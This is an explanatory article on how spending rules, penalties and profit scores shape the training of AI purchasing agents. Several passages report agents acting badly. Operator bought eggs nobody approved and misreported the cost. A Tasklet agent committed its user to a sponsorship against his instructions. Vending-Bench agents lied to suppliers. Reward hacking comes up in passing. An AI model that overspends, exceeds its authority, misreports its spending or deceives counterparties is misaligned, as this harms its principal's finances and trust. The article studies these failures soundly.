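# Spending limits, cost penalties and profit scores in the training of AI purchasing agents

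## How simulated money enters an agent's training

A purchasing agent is an AI system that can spend money on someone's behalf, by buying goods, booking travel, ordering stock for a business or paying for services. The person or firm whose money it spends is the principal. Most of the agents described below run on a large language model, a program that produces text. The model is connected to tools, which are commands such as "search the catalogue" or "book this room" that the model writes and other software carries out.

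Developers can train a purchasing agent without real money by building a simulated shop, airline or company with prices and having the agent spend simulated money there thousands of times. They then have to decide how to treat that spending. The software can refuse a purchase above a limit, allow it but fail the whole attempt afterwards, subtract something from the score for spending, or score the agent on the money left at the end. These rules reward different behaviour, and it isn't obvious which gives the best grounds for expecting care with a real bank account. The evidence is also somewhat indirect, because most experiments that compare spending rules side by side budget steps, tool calls or tokens (the word fragments a model produces) rather than dollars.

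### Learning from a number

Purchasing agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number for the result and shifts towards whatever scored higher. The *agent* is the part that chooses actions. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on and gets responses from, such as a shop's search engine and checkout. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the user's request until the agent makes the purchase or runs out of steps. The *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has received so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and training changes the model's internal numbers.

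Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ShopSimulator*, a shopping environment from Alibaba, write one step of the simpler kind of shopping task as

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, G), \qquad o_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(o_t, a_t).$$

Here $G$ is the user's goal and $o_t$ is the current observation, such as a page of search results. The policy $\pi$ produces an action $a_t$, and the environment $\mathcal{E}$ returns the next page.

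The *grader* is the program that computes a score for each episode, and that score is the *reward*. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt the same task eight times and subtracted the average reward of the eight attempts from each attempt's own reward. The update makes the policy more likely to take the actions in an attempt if this difference is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Other recent travel and shopping agents train with similar methods.

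If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. So if a grader gives the same reward to a $60 purchase and a $95 purchase, the policy can't learn from that reward to save the $35.

A model can also earn a high score in a way the grader's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In interviews about training environments conducted by Epoch AI, a research institute, people consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a mark of quality.

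### Where the money is

To an agent, a simulated shop is mostly text. WebShop, a widely used one, has 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions, according to *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025). The agent types searches, clicks on products, picks a colour or size and buys, and the purchase ends the episode. The WebShop prompts in *RewardFlow* (2026) give the agent only the task, the current page and a list of the actions the page allows. Other environments look more like real websites. According to The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), one tiny company copied the United Airlines site so closely that the airline's lawyers sent a takedown notice, and the company's founder renamed the copy "Fly Unified".

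The hotel service in *Agent-World* (2026) records its bookings in a file that starts as an empty list. When the agent calls the booking tool, the tool appends an entry with a booking number, hotel, room rate, user, payment link and status. No other tool can write to that file, and no money moves.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to a simulated retailer and airline, where an agent serves simulated customers. The price of a water bottle in the order records is a field containing 54.04, and the customer's credit card is a string of characters. After the conversation, the grader compares the whole database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

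In the simulated airline and shop, the tools enforce some rules about money and leave others to the agent. If the agent tries to pay with a method missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. The tool does not check the baggage allowance, so if the agent enters the wrong number of bags for the passenger to pay for, the tool accepts it.

Prices in these simulated environments are fixed or nearly fixed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes how TravelPlanner, a trip-planning test that several of the works below adapt, answers flight searches from a local table of 3,827,361 records that its creators collected from real services. *Trip+* (2026) uses reproducible reference costs instead of live fares. The sandbox in *DeepTravel* (2025) is closer to a changing market because it stores real query results and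 refreshes them every 24 hours.

The environment's builders also choose the spending limit. *TREK* (2026), another trip-planning test, describes how in unusually explicit terms. A script finds the cheapest plan that satisfies the request, then sets the limit 2 to 10 percent above that cost for a tight task and 35 to 80 percent above it for a loose one. In a third group of tasks, the limit is below the cost of the cheapest valid plan, so no plan can fit. The difference between a budget and a price starts to matter when the limit is slack, meaning higher than the task needs.

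### A limit and a price

A budget lets the agent spend up to a limit without penalty. If $V$ is the value of what the agent buys, $C$ its cost and $B$ the budget, the problem is to maximize $V$ subject to $C \le B$. With a cost penalty, the problem is instead to maximize $V - \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ is the value a dollar must bring in to be worth spending. Each dollar spent, including the first, then subtracts $\lambda$ from the agent's score.

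Suppose the same phone charger is on sale at $12 and at $19, and the spending limit is $20. With only the limit, both purchases score the same. With a penalty of 0.01 per dollar spent, the cheaper one scores 0.07 higher. But the penalty doesn't rule out any purchase, so an improvement that adds 0.5 to the score justifies spending an extra $49, even if the principal can't spare it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, make a related distinction between the budget, which is fixed beforehand, and the cost, which is the tool calls and tokens the run used. In *CostBench* (2025), the agent's objective is to reach a stated goal at the lowest total cost, where the costs are again charges for using tools.

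*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) describes an intermediate approach in which the agent must first stay within its budget, then get as much reward as possible, and spend less only to break ties. An agent following this rule would buy the $12 charger, but it would also pay the extra $7 for any improvement, however slight.

Some designs discourage the agent from leaving money unspent. A TravelPlanner prompt in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) calls the budget "a meaningful target, not an upper bound". It forbids going over the budget, but it also tells the model to reconsider a plan that uses less than half of it. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) also uses TravelPlanner as a training environment, and its example is a trip for one person with $1,700. Under the prompt's rule, the model would have to reconsider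 an $800 plan for that traveller. This suits someone who has set aside $1,700 for a good holiday, but not someone who meant $1,700 as a maximum.

Training environments represent limits and prices in four ways. Under an enforced limit, the environment refuses a purchase that would exceed it or ends the episode. A graded limit lets the purchase go through, but the grader then withholds the reward or gives a negative one. A penalty reduces the reward for money spent or overspent. Developers either fix the penalty rate before training or use a learned price (a Lagrange multiplier), which rises while the agent breaks the limit too much and falls while it complies. A final-balance score is the money, or the money plus stock, that the agent holds when the run ends. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses this kind of score for an agent that is given $500 and a vending machine to run.

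Under an enforced or graded limit, spending below the limit does not lower the agent's score. With a final-balance score, each dollar spent lowers the score by a dollar unless it comes back as sales or stock. A penalty lowers the score for all spending if it starts at the first dollar, but only for the excess if it starts above the limit.

Some systems combine spending limits with cost penalties. In *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026), a software monitor rejects any choice that would exceed the trip's budget, and the training reward also subtracts a term proportional to the overspend. Money may also be only one of several considerations in the reward. *RealWorldShop* (2026) adds terms for the task, accuracy about the catalogue, meeting constraints and correct tool use, then subtracts a penalty for invalid behaviour. Depending on the weights, high scores on other terms in such a reward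 can outweigh a broken constraint.

### Why the agent must see its balance

Suppose an agent with $1,000 for a trip has reached the hotel page. It can afford a $400 room if the flights cost $500, but not if they cost $700. The page looks the same in both cases, so a policy whose only input is the current page must treat them alike, whatever reward it is trained with.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives a small formal example and concludes that the policy has to take in both the state of the world and the remaining budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, for a limit that must hold at every moment, the running total of past costs is enough, so the agent does not need the list of payments or their order.

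Lamb and colleagues build this in directly. The agent reads its total budget $B_0$ at the start, and after every turn the environment updates the remainder,

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t),$$

and writes it into the next observation. The cost $\kappa(a_t)$ of an action counts steps, tokens or calls to other software in their experiments, and they leave monetary spending to future work. For a purchasing agent it would be the price paid.

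A language model can in principle add up past prices from its own record of the episode, but stating the balance is useful because that record may be incomplete. One of the WebShop prompts in *RewardFlow* contains no history, and another contains only the most recent steps. That does no harm in WebShop, where an episode has one purchase, but it would when booking a trip, where the flights can drop out of the prompt before the agent gets to the hotel. Bui and colleagues also suggest that the model attends less to the budget in the original request as search results and reasoning pile up, so their monitor keeps the running total outside the model.

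Liu and colleagues measured the effect of showing agents their remaining budget, counted in tool calls instead of money. The agents answered hard research questions by searching the web, and an add-on reported the used and remaining calls after each tool response. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 100 calls per tool, accuracy on one benchmark was 12.6 percent without the add-on and 14.6 percent with it, a gain not much larger than the reported error of 1.2 points. With the add-on and a budget of only 10 calls per tool, accuracy was 12.8 percent, at about two thirds of the cost of the 100-call run without it.

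This result does not carry over directly to shopping. Part of the benefit came from agents using more of a large allowance, where agents without the add-on had stopped early, and the add-on's message ends with an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. That suits a search agent, which gains nothing by leaving calls unused, but money a purchasing agent doesn't spend still belongs to the principal. Showing the balance lets the policy depend on the money left, but the reward has to determine whether the agent learns to spend it or save it.

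### Three pairs of headphones

One small purchase is enough to compare the formulations. A user wants headphones for at most $100 and lists five requirements. The shop has three candidates.

| Headphones | Price | Requirements met | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| B | $95 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| C | $120 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |

The value is the share of requirements met, with all requirements weighted equally and price excluded. A and B are within the spending limit, and C is $20 over it. The request does not make clear whether the fourth requirement is worth $35 to this user.

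Now suppose the reward is the value alone, and eight attempts early in training produce three purchases of A, three of B and two of C. The average reward is 6.2 / 8 = 0.775. Each purchase of A is 0.175 below the average, each purchase of B is 0.025 above it and each purchase of C is 0.225 above it. The update makes A less likely, B slightly more likely and C much more likely. But once the attempts are half B and half C, the average is 0.9, so B is 0.1 below it and C is 0.1 above it. Training keeps moving the policy towards C as long as any attempt still buys something else.

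The request included the words "at most $100", but the reward did not depend on them, so they did not affect the direction of training. The calculation would be the same if C cost $1,200. A capable model might still respect the limit out of habits from earlier training, but this reward works against those habits. Lamb and colleagues trained a comparable baseline, with the budget in its prompt and a reward for task success only. It did better than the untrained model but still complied poorly with its budgets for steps, tokens and software calls.

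## What careful spending requires of an agent

Buying the $120 headphones breaks the user's stated limit, and a program can check that easily. Most people want more than that from someone who holds their card. They would be annoyed with an assistant who stayed under $100 by buying a pair that fell apart in a week, or who spent $95 only because $95 was available. Care with someone else's money consists of at least five things. A careful agent

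1. spends only what the principal authorised;
2. does not use up an allowance because it is there;
3. pays more when the better purchase is worth it to the principal and the limit allows it;
4. stops and reports when it cannot do the task within the limit;
5. deals honestly with sellers and customers.

### One failure at a time

An agent can fail any one of these requirements and satisfy the rest. Suppose the principal needs a cable to connect a laptop to a screen and allows $40. A $9 cable would do, but the agent buys a $38 one with gold-plated plugs. It stayed within its authority, misled nobody and finished the task, but it wasted $29.

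Training that punishes overspending too hard could teach an agent to buy things that are too cheap for the job. For example, an agent with $200 to spend on a printer for an office that prints 200 pages a day might choose a $70 home model that wears out within a year, when a $150 model would have lasted for years. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests for both mistakes by having agents choose among tools with made-up prices, such as 18 units for a local keyword search and 260 for a deep-research tool. In some tasks the expensive tool is unnecessary, and in others the cheap one cannot solve the problem. The test measures this trade-off rather than shopping itself, but the mixture of tasks is sensible, because an agent that always chose the cheapest option would get full marks if every upgrade were needless.

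Suppose an office needs toner and lets its purchasing agent spend up to $50, but every cartridge that fits the printer costs at least $70. The agent orders a $45 cartridge made for a different printer. This keeps to the limit, but the office can't use the cartridge. The agent should have bought nothing and told the office why.

Dishonesty can look like careful spending. An agent booking a hotel room might get $40 off by inventing an offer from a rival hotel. The lie saves the principal $40 and raises any score that counts only money. Agents in some runs of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, have lied to suppliers and customers in much the same way.

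If an agent makes a good purchase that nobody asked for, its only failure is that it lacked the authority to buy. An example is buying the right cable at the right price for someone who only wanted to know what cables cost.

A grader needs different information to catch each of these failures. To check a limit, it needs the limit and the price paid. Catching the gold-plated cable also requires knowing that a $9 cable was on sale and would have worked. Whether the $150 printer was worth the extra $80 depends on what the office values, which the shop's database does not contain. Recognising a correct refusal requires knowing that no acceptable purchase existed, which the environment's builder can arrange in advance. The hotel lie appears only in the agent's messages, since the payment record shows just a discount.

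### Two purchases nobody approved

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for the user, in January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT that July, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to his grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. A $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43, though Operator reported it as $19.68. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone.

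Several things went wrong, including the price and the report. But even if Operator had bought the cheapest eggs in the city and reported the exact cost, it would still have spent money when the user had only asked it to look. OpenAI's rules already required Operator to get the user's confirmation before a purchase. The company told The Washington Post that the agent had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator sometimes did not ask.

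The second case involved far more money. One evening in January, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, asked an agent on Tasklet, an automation service, to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent texted people connected with the event and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about US$31,000) for a corporate sponsorship, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the original New York Times report. A later CBS News summary, *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, rounds the sum to $30,000 and describes it as the price of the speaking slot. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

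Neither article quotes the instruction the agent went against, so it isn't clear whether Heyneman had named a sum. Andrew Lee, Tasklet's founder, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. An instruction to get a speech at Davos could well conflict with one not to spend much, since there may be no cheap way to get the speech.

The Davos agent also never paid anyone. It promised money in a conversation, so a card with a $500 limit would not have stopped it. The requirement to spend only what the principal authorised therefore has to cover what an agent agrees to as well as what it pays.

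The two anecdotes show that this failure is possible in products people were already using, in one case despite a rule the developer had written to prevent it. They are too few to estimate how often it happens.

### Four test purchases

The headphones from the earlier example can serve as a test. Pairs A, B and C again cost $60, $95 and $120 and meet three, four and five of the user's five requirements. The user's instructions about money change from one purchase to the next, and the standard is what a careful human assistant would do.

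When a user states a limit of $100 and the card allows $500, a careful assistant keeps to the $100. She buys A or B, or asks the user whether the last requirement is worth going $20 over for C. People differ on whether she should bother them with that question. They also differ on what the $100 includes. An $8 delivery fee, for example, would bring B to $103. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a JD.com test in which agents put together baskets of goods, applies the budget to the final amount after coupons and delivery, which is probably what most shoppers mean.

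If an AI agent gets this wrong, the bank may not help. Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, told the personal-finance publisher Kiplinger that banks hold a customer responsible for purchases by an agent the customer authorised. He suggests giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance, which brings the spending the card allows closer to what the user intended. New payment protocols record what the person authorised, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that a dispute can then depend on what the agent saw and accepted.

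*A slack limit.* The user now says "up to $300", and the shop also stocks a pair D, which costs $290 and meets the same five requirements as C. A careful assistant does not buy D. She would probably buy C and leave $180 unspent, though some users would rather have B and save another $25. A few would be disappointed with either, because they meant $300 as a target, as people often do with a wedding present. The wording of the request can help show which is meant. Li and colleagues give some of their tasks a cap, which sets only an upper bound, and others an approximate target or a range, so that a basket that is too cheap counts as wrong.

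*A limit too low for any acceptable purchase.* With $40 to spend, the assistant can't afford pair A. The shop has a $35 pair that meets one requirement, but a careful assistant doesn't buy it. She reports that the cheapest acceptable pair costs $60 and asks whether to raise the limit or drop a requirement. TREK's trip planners face the same situation when no valid plan fits the budget. People disagree about near misses. If an acceptable pair cost $41, many users would be irritated by a question over one dollar, but others would want to be asked, because a person who sets a limit of $40 may have only $40. It is also unclear how many shops the assistant should try before giving up.

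Cases with no stated limit are the hardest to judge, because the assistant has to work out how much authority she has. She might buy a $15 cable without asking but call before buying a $900 camera. For purchases between those prices, she would consider what the person she is buying for usually pays, whether the shop accepts returns and whether the seller seems reliable.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied when people would let an agent buy for them. Fifteen raters played the part of a shopper across 270 cases of buying clothes and booking hotels. Each case showed the shopper's history, the product information, the return policy, availability and the price relative to a ceiling for that category. The raters chose the furthest step they would let an agent take: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. Most of their judgments were "confirm first",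 so a price under the ceiling was often not enough for them to allow an automatic purchase.

The raters disagreed with one another, but each was fairly consistent in their own judgments. A simple program that learned from 30 to 40 of one person's answers reached a median score of 0.79 at predicting that person's remaining answers, better than any combination of model and prompt that Shimizu and colleagues tried. What it learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels. Two of the raters were also study authors, but leaving them out did not change the overall pattern.

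The sixteen language models in the study were much more willing to buy. They went ahead with products that suited the shopper badly or for which they had themselves flagged missing evidence. The prompt partly explains this, because it stated that the user did not want interruptions and that stopping at a recommendation left the job unfinished, though real users do give such instructions. Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would hand over routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase on its own.

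Always asking for approval isn't the careful policy either. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), which comes from a company that sells fraud detection for agents, puts the median payment by an agent at $0.007 and the cost of one human review at about a dollar, 143 times as much. A dollar is reasonable for reviewing the headphones purchase but absurd for reviewing a payment of less than a cent. For payments that small, the principal would do better to approve a total in advance.

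### Nine models haggling over 50 products

Three of the four test purchases have rough counterparts in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which language models bargained with each other over cars, electronic devices and homes. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against all nine, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had instructions in its prompt to get the lowest price it could and not to exceed its budget "under any circumstances", and the seller had instructions not to sell below cost. A negotiation ended when the buyer accepted or refused, or after 30 rounds, and GPT-4o read the messages to determine the price and whether the buyer had agreed.

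Every pair of models bargained over each of 50 products once at each of five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. The last column shows the budgets for one car in the dataset, a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596.

| Budget level | Amount | For the Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | $32,394 |
| Retail | Retail price | $26,995 |
| Mid | Halfway between retail and cost | $24,296 |
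| Wholesale | Cost | $21,596 |
| Low | 0.8 × cost | $17,277 |

The high budget is a loose limit, while the low budget can be met only if the seller breaks its instructions and sells at a loss. Zhu and colleagues measured the percentage of all negotiations in which each model bought above its budget and the percentage in which it sold below cost.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
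| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

No buyer went over budget at the retail or high level, so all the breaches came from the three tighter levels. The clean record at the two looser levels is weak evidence of careful spending, because going over budget there would have meant paying more than the shop's list price. If each level contributed a fifth of the negotiations, as the design implies, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 20 percent of the tight ones and GPT-3.5 in about 10 percent. This may explain why GPT-3.5's rate is given as "over 10%" in the study's text but 6.25 in its table. The rates also count negotiations that ended without a deal, so a buyer that seldom agrees to anything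 will look safe.

At the high budget, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer disclosed it, the seller raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. GPT-4o-mini was the best of the nine models at keeping to its budget, but it still overpaid when the budget was high.

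The average discount also fell as the budget rose, and was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest. Zhu and colleagues conclude that buyers with plenty of money settle early, at the first price their budget covers. But some of the gap could come from arithmetic. A buyer with only $17,277 for the Camry needs a 36 percent discount to stay within budget, so buyers that obey their limits will show bigger discounts at low budgets whether or not they bargain harder. The payments above list price are firmer evidence that a loose limit makes some agents careless, since the need to stay within budget doesn't explain them.

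Some buyers had trouble ending the negotiation when their budget was too small. Qwen2.5-7B in particular kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out. The principal loses only time and computing, but an agent that keeps bargaining never reports that the purchase is impossible.

The buyer's model affected the price less than the seller's. On 39 purchases that every pairing completed, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5 as the buyer raised the average payment by about 2 percent, while making the same switch for the seller lowered it by 14 percent. The sales were simulated, and Zhu and colleagues used a single prompt that they deliberately did not tune, so the exact rates might change with different wording.

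### Newer models

All nine models are now old, and the weakest were already old when Zhu and colleagues tested them. More recent work suggests that the strongest models now rarely make the crudest errors, at least when the terms are clear. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts and gave the models the formulas for profit. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, the middle tier in 0.6 percent and the flagship models in none.

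Strong models do less well in other settings. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), where one seller deals with several buyers, frontier models sold below their own cost in as many as 38.3 percent of episodes. A much smaller model did so in 7.5 percent of episodes before reinforcement learning in that environment, and in none of 256 afterwards. This suggests that an agent can learn to respect a strict price limit, but the final test used the same kind of negotiation as the training, so it doesn't show whether the agent would do so elsewhere.

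*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) measures how much of the available price range an agent wins from suppliers while running a simulated online business. An agent that accepts the opening quote scores 0.50. The 18 models scored between 0.596 (Kimi K2.6) and 0.811 (Claude Opus 4.7), so all of them bargained with some success, but none got suppliers down to their lowest price.

Li and colleagues tested 11 agents on 291 baskets, each with and without extended thinking, and the final payment fell within the budget in 53.6 to 87.3 percent of tasks. The failures can't all be overspending, because some budgets also have a lower bound. The coupon results are a clearer measure of waste, because an agent can miss a coupon and stay within budget while the principal pays more than necessary. GPT-5.5 found the best legal combination of coupons in 94.2 percent of tasks with thinking and 39.2 percent without it.

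The closest thing to a current test with real payments is *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026). Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, the company that operates the gateway they used to run the models. Twelve models bought data for a client with USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, in 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 without a payment or budget error. Across all twelve models, 93.8 percent of runs passed on tasks about working within a budget, but only 65.7 percent passed on tasks about dishonest sellers. Each model attempted each task once, and the sums were tiny. Each task also had only one budget, so the benchmark didn't test whether newer models still grow careless when the allowance is larger.

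Their results show that an agent can keep to a budget without spending well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks, yet it paid all nine times a seller asked it to pay again for data it had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times. In one task with a budget of $0.024, both had already spent $0.012 when a seller asked for another $0.001 for a filing sheet they had already paid for. Sonnet paid and finished at $0.013. Opus bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010 and finished at $0.022. The grader passed Opus and failed Sonnet for the duplicate payment, although Sonnet's client spent less. A client who looks only at the total would prefer Sonnet's choice, but one who doesn't want an agent that pays twice whenever a seller asks would prefer Opus's.

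## Limits enforced at payment

The most direct way to keep an agent from spending more than $100 is to have the checkout refuse. The environment keeps a running balance that starts at the spending limit $B$, and every attempted purchase goes through the same steps:

1. The agent requests a purchase.
2. The environment looks up the cost $c_t$, including delivery and fees if the limit covers them.
3. It compares $c_t$ with the remaining balance $b_t$.
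4. If the balance covers the cost, the purchase goes through and the balance becomes $b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t$.
5. If it doesn't, nothing changes hands and the balance stays the same.

The balance starts at $B$, and the comparison in step 3 keeps any purchase from pushing it below zero, so the agent's total spending never exceeds $B$. Lamb and colleagues make the same subtraction, but in most of their training runs the balance can go negative, so the limit is not enforced.

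### After a failed check

Environments differ in how they handle purchases the agent can't afford. With a *declined purchase*, the agent gets an error message and carries on with the money it still has. An environment can also *remove the action* before the agent chooses, which reinforcement-learning researchers call masking. A *terminated run* stops at the failed check. In Lamb and colleagues' version, the environment halts the episode just before the action that would overdraw the budget, then scores what the agent has achieved so far. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models learning chess, ends the run and subtracts a fixed penalty when the model picks a forbidden move.

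A *bankruptcy rule* checks the balance after the agent has paid. The table shows what each rule does when an agent with $100 tries to buy headphones C for $120.

| Rule | Result of trying to buy C | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Declined purchase | Error message, balance still $100 | Buy A or B, or stop |
| Removed action | C is not among the options | Buy A or B, or stop |
| Terminated run | Episode ends with nothing bought | Nothing |
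| Bankruptcy rule | Agent gets C, balance is −$20 | Depends on how long it may stay overdrawn |

Bankruptcy rules vary in strictness. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which has language models manage a merchant's cash over a series of deals, ends the session the first time cash falls below a threshold (zero by default), and the remaining periods earn no profit. *E-Commerce Bench* ends a run only after ten overdrawn mornings in a row, and agents have no tool for checking the length of their current streak. Of its 90 episodes, 17 had at least one overdrawn morning and ten ended in bankruptcy. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17, before any of their sales revenue had arrived. One Claude Opus 4.6 run survived fifteen overdrawn mornings because no ten were consecutive.

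These rules test whether a business stays solvent, and they make poor spending limits. If a principal puts $500 into a vending machine and would be upset to lose $200, a rule that takes effect only when the balance reaches zero won't prevent that loss.

### Paid tools and a hard budget

A spending limit enforced at payment does not depend on what the agent has learned. It works even if nobody trained the agent to save money, or if a dishonest seller has talked it into a bad deal. But it covers only payments that pass through the check, not promises like the one the Davos agent made.

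An agent can also fail while staying within its limit. If the agent with $1,000 for a trip spends $700 on flights and the cheapest room costs $400, the booking service rejects the room purchase, and the principal has flights but no room.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, built a planner called INTENT to catch this kind of dead end before the agent spends the money. They used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a test in which a language model answers requests by calling online services. Each task offered 20 tools, each with an invented price drawn at random between 5 and 50. The budget was 50, which covers fewer than two calls at the average price. Because the calls have prices, this test is closer to shopping than one that only counts steps, though the agent isn't buying anything for a customer.

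INTENT sits between the model and the tools, and the model gets no further training. When the model proposes a paid call, INTENT simulates the rest of the model's plan as if every call worked. It then divides each call's price by the predicted chance of success, because agents tend to retry until they get what they wanted. A call that costs 20 and works half the time counts as 40. If the plan also needs a call that costs 15 and works three times in four, that adds 20, for a total of 60. In the experiments, INTENT halved this total to make the estimate less pessimistic, which gives 30. INTENT allows the proposed call if the balance covers both its price and this reduced total. Otherwise it blocks the call and shows the model the predicted plan so that it can find another. If the model proposes the same call again, INTENT allows it as long as the balance covers the price.

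The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model stayed within budget, and the percentage it solved without exceeding the budget.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5 | 19.1 | 24.7 | 18.1 |
| Prices and spending shown | 67.2 | 30.9 | 87.6 | 48.5 |
| Search that drops over-budget branches | 100 | 44.9 | 100 | 57.2 |
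| INTENT | 100 | 63.8 | 100 | 76.0 |

The hard limit helped the models solve more tasks within budget, partly because a model that can't make an expensive call can still look for a cheaper way. INTENT's extra planning used 1.7 times as many tokens as the plain GPT-4.1 mini agent and 2.4 times as many as the plain GPT-5 nano agent. Because prices were random, a tool that costs 45 is on average no better than one that costs 8, so the experiment can't show whether the planner would block an expensive purchase that was worth the money.

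*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model unchanged and enforces a hard budget, in this case on tool calls and tokens. Its planner explores several lines of research and favors the higher-valued ones more strongly as the budget runs down. It raises each line's estimated value to a power equal to one divided by the share of the budget left, then picks a line with probability proportional to the result. Given two lines valued at 0.8 and 0.4, it picks the better one 67 percent of the time with a full budget, 80 percent with half left and 94 percent with a quarter left. With a small budget, this method beat parallel attempts that had four times the resources. However, the restraint comes from a formula outside the model, so it is lost when the formula is removed.

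### What a perfect record leaves out

GPT-4.1 mini had a perfect record behind INTENT. The same model, with the prices and its running total in view but nothing to stop it, overspent in 32.8 percent of tasks. Those models had no training behind the planner, but training behind an enforced limit raises the same worry:

1. If the environment refuses every purchase above the limit, no training episode contains one.
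2. Training changes the policy only through the rewards of episodes that took place.
3. Training therefore never marks overspending as worse than compliance, and an agent that would stop by itself has the same record as one that wouldn't.
4. If a refusal costs nothing, trying C first and settling for B scores as well as buying B straight away.
5. The card from the earlier test purchase allows $500 although the principal said $100, so it accepts C.

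So an agent that never overspent in training can still spend $120 when told to spend $100. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that compliance in their own truncated runs is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop without a cutoff.

The values used earlier, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, can be used to check the fourth premise. If the checkout always refuses C, both habits earn the same reward, 0.8. If C has a one-in-ten chance of going through, perhaps because the enforced limit is sometimes looser than the stated one, trying C first earns 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 on average, so training favours that habit.

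The argument is that the principal can't tell from the training record whether the agent will overspend. It may not, because a model may start training with a strong habit of doing what people ask and never try C.

An agent's dependence on refused payments also matters only if the refusals stop. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots with a filter that corrects unsafe actions, and keeps the filter on after training so that the robots learn to cooperate with it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) says that an agent may come to depend on such a filter, but that this is harmless as long as the filter stays on. For shopping, the equivalent would be a card loaded with exactly the $100 the principal named. This works for a single purchase, but is harder in a household or office where one card pays for everything and the limits on particular purchases exist only in people's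 instructions.

### Charging for refusals

An obvious repair is to make refused attempts expensive. With a fee of $f$ for each refusal and a probability $p$ that the checkout accepts C, trying C first earns

$$p \times 1.0 + (1 - p)(0.8 - f).$$

If a purchase is certain to be refused, any fee makes the attempt a mistake. Ending the run has the same effect as a fee of 0.8, because the agent loses everything it would have earned with B. When a refusal ends the run, the agent should try C only if it is more than 80 percent sure the purchase will go through.

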